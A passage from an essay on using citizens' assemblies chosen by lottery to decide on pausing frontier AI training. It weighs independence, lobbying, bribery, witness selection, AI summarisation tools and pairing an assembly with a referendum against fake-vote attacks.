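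An assembly's independence is hard to achieve in practice, because somebody has to pay for the lottery, travel, interpreters and staff. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, March 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and other countries. The assembly was to begin with climate change and take up AI in early 2026. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign the assembly supports, published recommendations in July 2026 for bringing citizens into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. Links to governments give an assembly somebody to advise, but they also weaken its claim to be independent of them.

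Members from some countries would also be vulnerable to pressure from their own governments. In an assembly of 1,000 drawn in proportion to population, about 175 would come from China and 42 from the United States. American officials would ask whether the Chinese members were free to disagree with their government, and a repressive government could watch 175 people much more easily than millions of voters. Giving every country the same number of seats would reduce China's share, but people would no longer be equally represented.

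### Weighed against a mass vote

The main democratic objection to a lottery is that most people never get a say, even though everyone has the same chance of selection. With 1,000 seats and 8 billion people, that chance is one in 8 million. Even if organisers drew a new assembly every year for 70 years, a person's chance of ever being selected would be about one in 114,000.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related criticism, arguing that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on lotteries and structured debate and should look at the lasting publics through which large numbers of people form opinions and act together. An assembly may change its members' minds in a few weeks while everyone else's stay the same. If members recommended a pause that most people had never considered, politicians might find it easy to ignore them.

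Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out several models for involving the public, including an independent global assembly chosen by lottery together with community assemblies that people organise themselves. The community assemblies would let far more people take part. But because anyone could set one up, a company or campaign could set up hundreds, so the central body would have to treat their reports as arguments and not count them as votes.

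Small bodies are also easier to lobby. If an assembly of 1,000 opposed a pause by 520 to 480, a supporter would have to win over only 20 members for a tie. Bribing them at $1 million each would cost $20 million, a third of the cost of buying enough World IDs from opponents in the mass vote. But the buyer would have to approach strangers, any of whom might report so large an offer, and one report could end the scheme. Organisers can make bribery harder by keeping names private until the assembly ends and letting members vote in secret.

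Legal lobbying is more likely. In *Citizens' Assemblies*, Chwalisz told Stefanotti that selection by lottery removes the need for campaign money, and therefore much of the lobbying around it, because members can't seek re-election. That protection weakens when members serve long terms. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council including 100 representative citizens, who would be briefed for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three AI constitutions from drafts supplied partly by the leading companies. A member could spend two years meeting company representatives and might hope for a job at one of the companies afterwards.

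The briefing that assembly members receive may matter more than lobbying. DemNext points out that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise on AI, so an assembly on frontier models would need witnesses who work for those companies or used to. Whoever chose the witnesses could steer the members without breaking any rule. Organisers can publish all the evidence, let each side nominate experts and allow members to call further witnesses, but they still have to decide which groups count as sides. Voters in a mass vote can be steered too, though less visibly, because they get their information from campaigns, the news and, increasingly, chatbots.

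AI tools could let assemblies grow without losing the discussion. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels describes one such platform, Engaged California, which the state has used to ask people about AI and work. But Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that tools that summarise what people say tend to drop uncommon views and make groups appear more united than they are. In his hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary puts them under a vague heading about the community. He also notes that a few private firms, including large AI laboratories, control most of these tools. An assembly on the pace of AI would have good reason to avoid software from a company whose AI training it might stop.

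Perhaps the most common failure is that institutions don't act on the results. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) observes that most experiments in public deliberation have stayed small and seldom changed what institutions did. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention on Climate unfiltered, but he rejected some of them at once, and his government weakened others.

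### An assembly followed by a referendum

An assembly can write the question and leave the decision to a mass vote. Ireland has done this several times. Its assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66 percent of voters agreed in 2018. The assembly had spent months on a question politicians had avoided for years, and the referendum then gave every voter a say.

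A citizens' assembly and the wider electorate can also disagree. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens designed a new electoral system in 2004. The next year, 57.7 percent of voters supported the system, short of the 60 percent the government required. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes on the family and care, by 68 and 74 percent, after another assembly had recommended reform. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so nobody knows whether voters would have accepted the original.

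For the example vote, an assembly could fix the weakest part of the ballot, the phrase "above a set scale". Its members could hear from engineers, safety researchers and patients' groups, then choose a scale that would affect planned models. They could also decide whether training stops or continues after a tie.

A referendum afterwards would bring back every identity problem the lottery had avoided. The 4 million fake accounts would still tie the vote, no matter who wrote the question. If both the random sample and the referendum voters had to approve a pause, fake votes could still block it, as in a two-chamber vote.

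The organisers could instead use the assembly to settle close results. They might announce in advance that the assembly's recommendation will stand if the winning margin is smaller than the highest plausible number of fake votes. In the example vote, the margin is 4 million and up to 5 million votes may be fake, so the assembly would decide. The organisers would have to keep its recommendation secret until voting had ended, because an attacker who knew that the assembly shared their view could use fake votes to turn a clear defeat into a close one.
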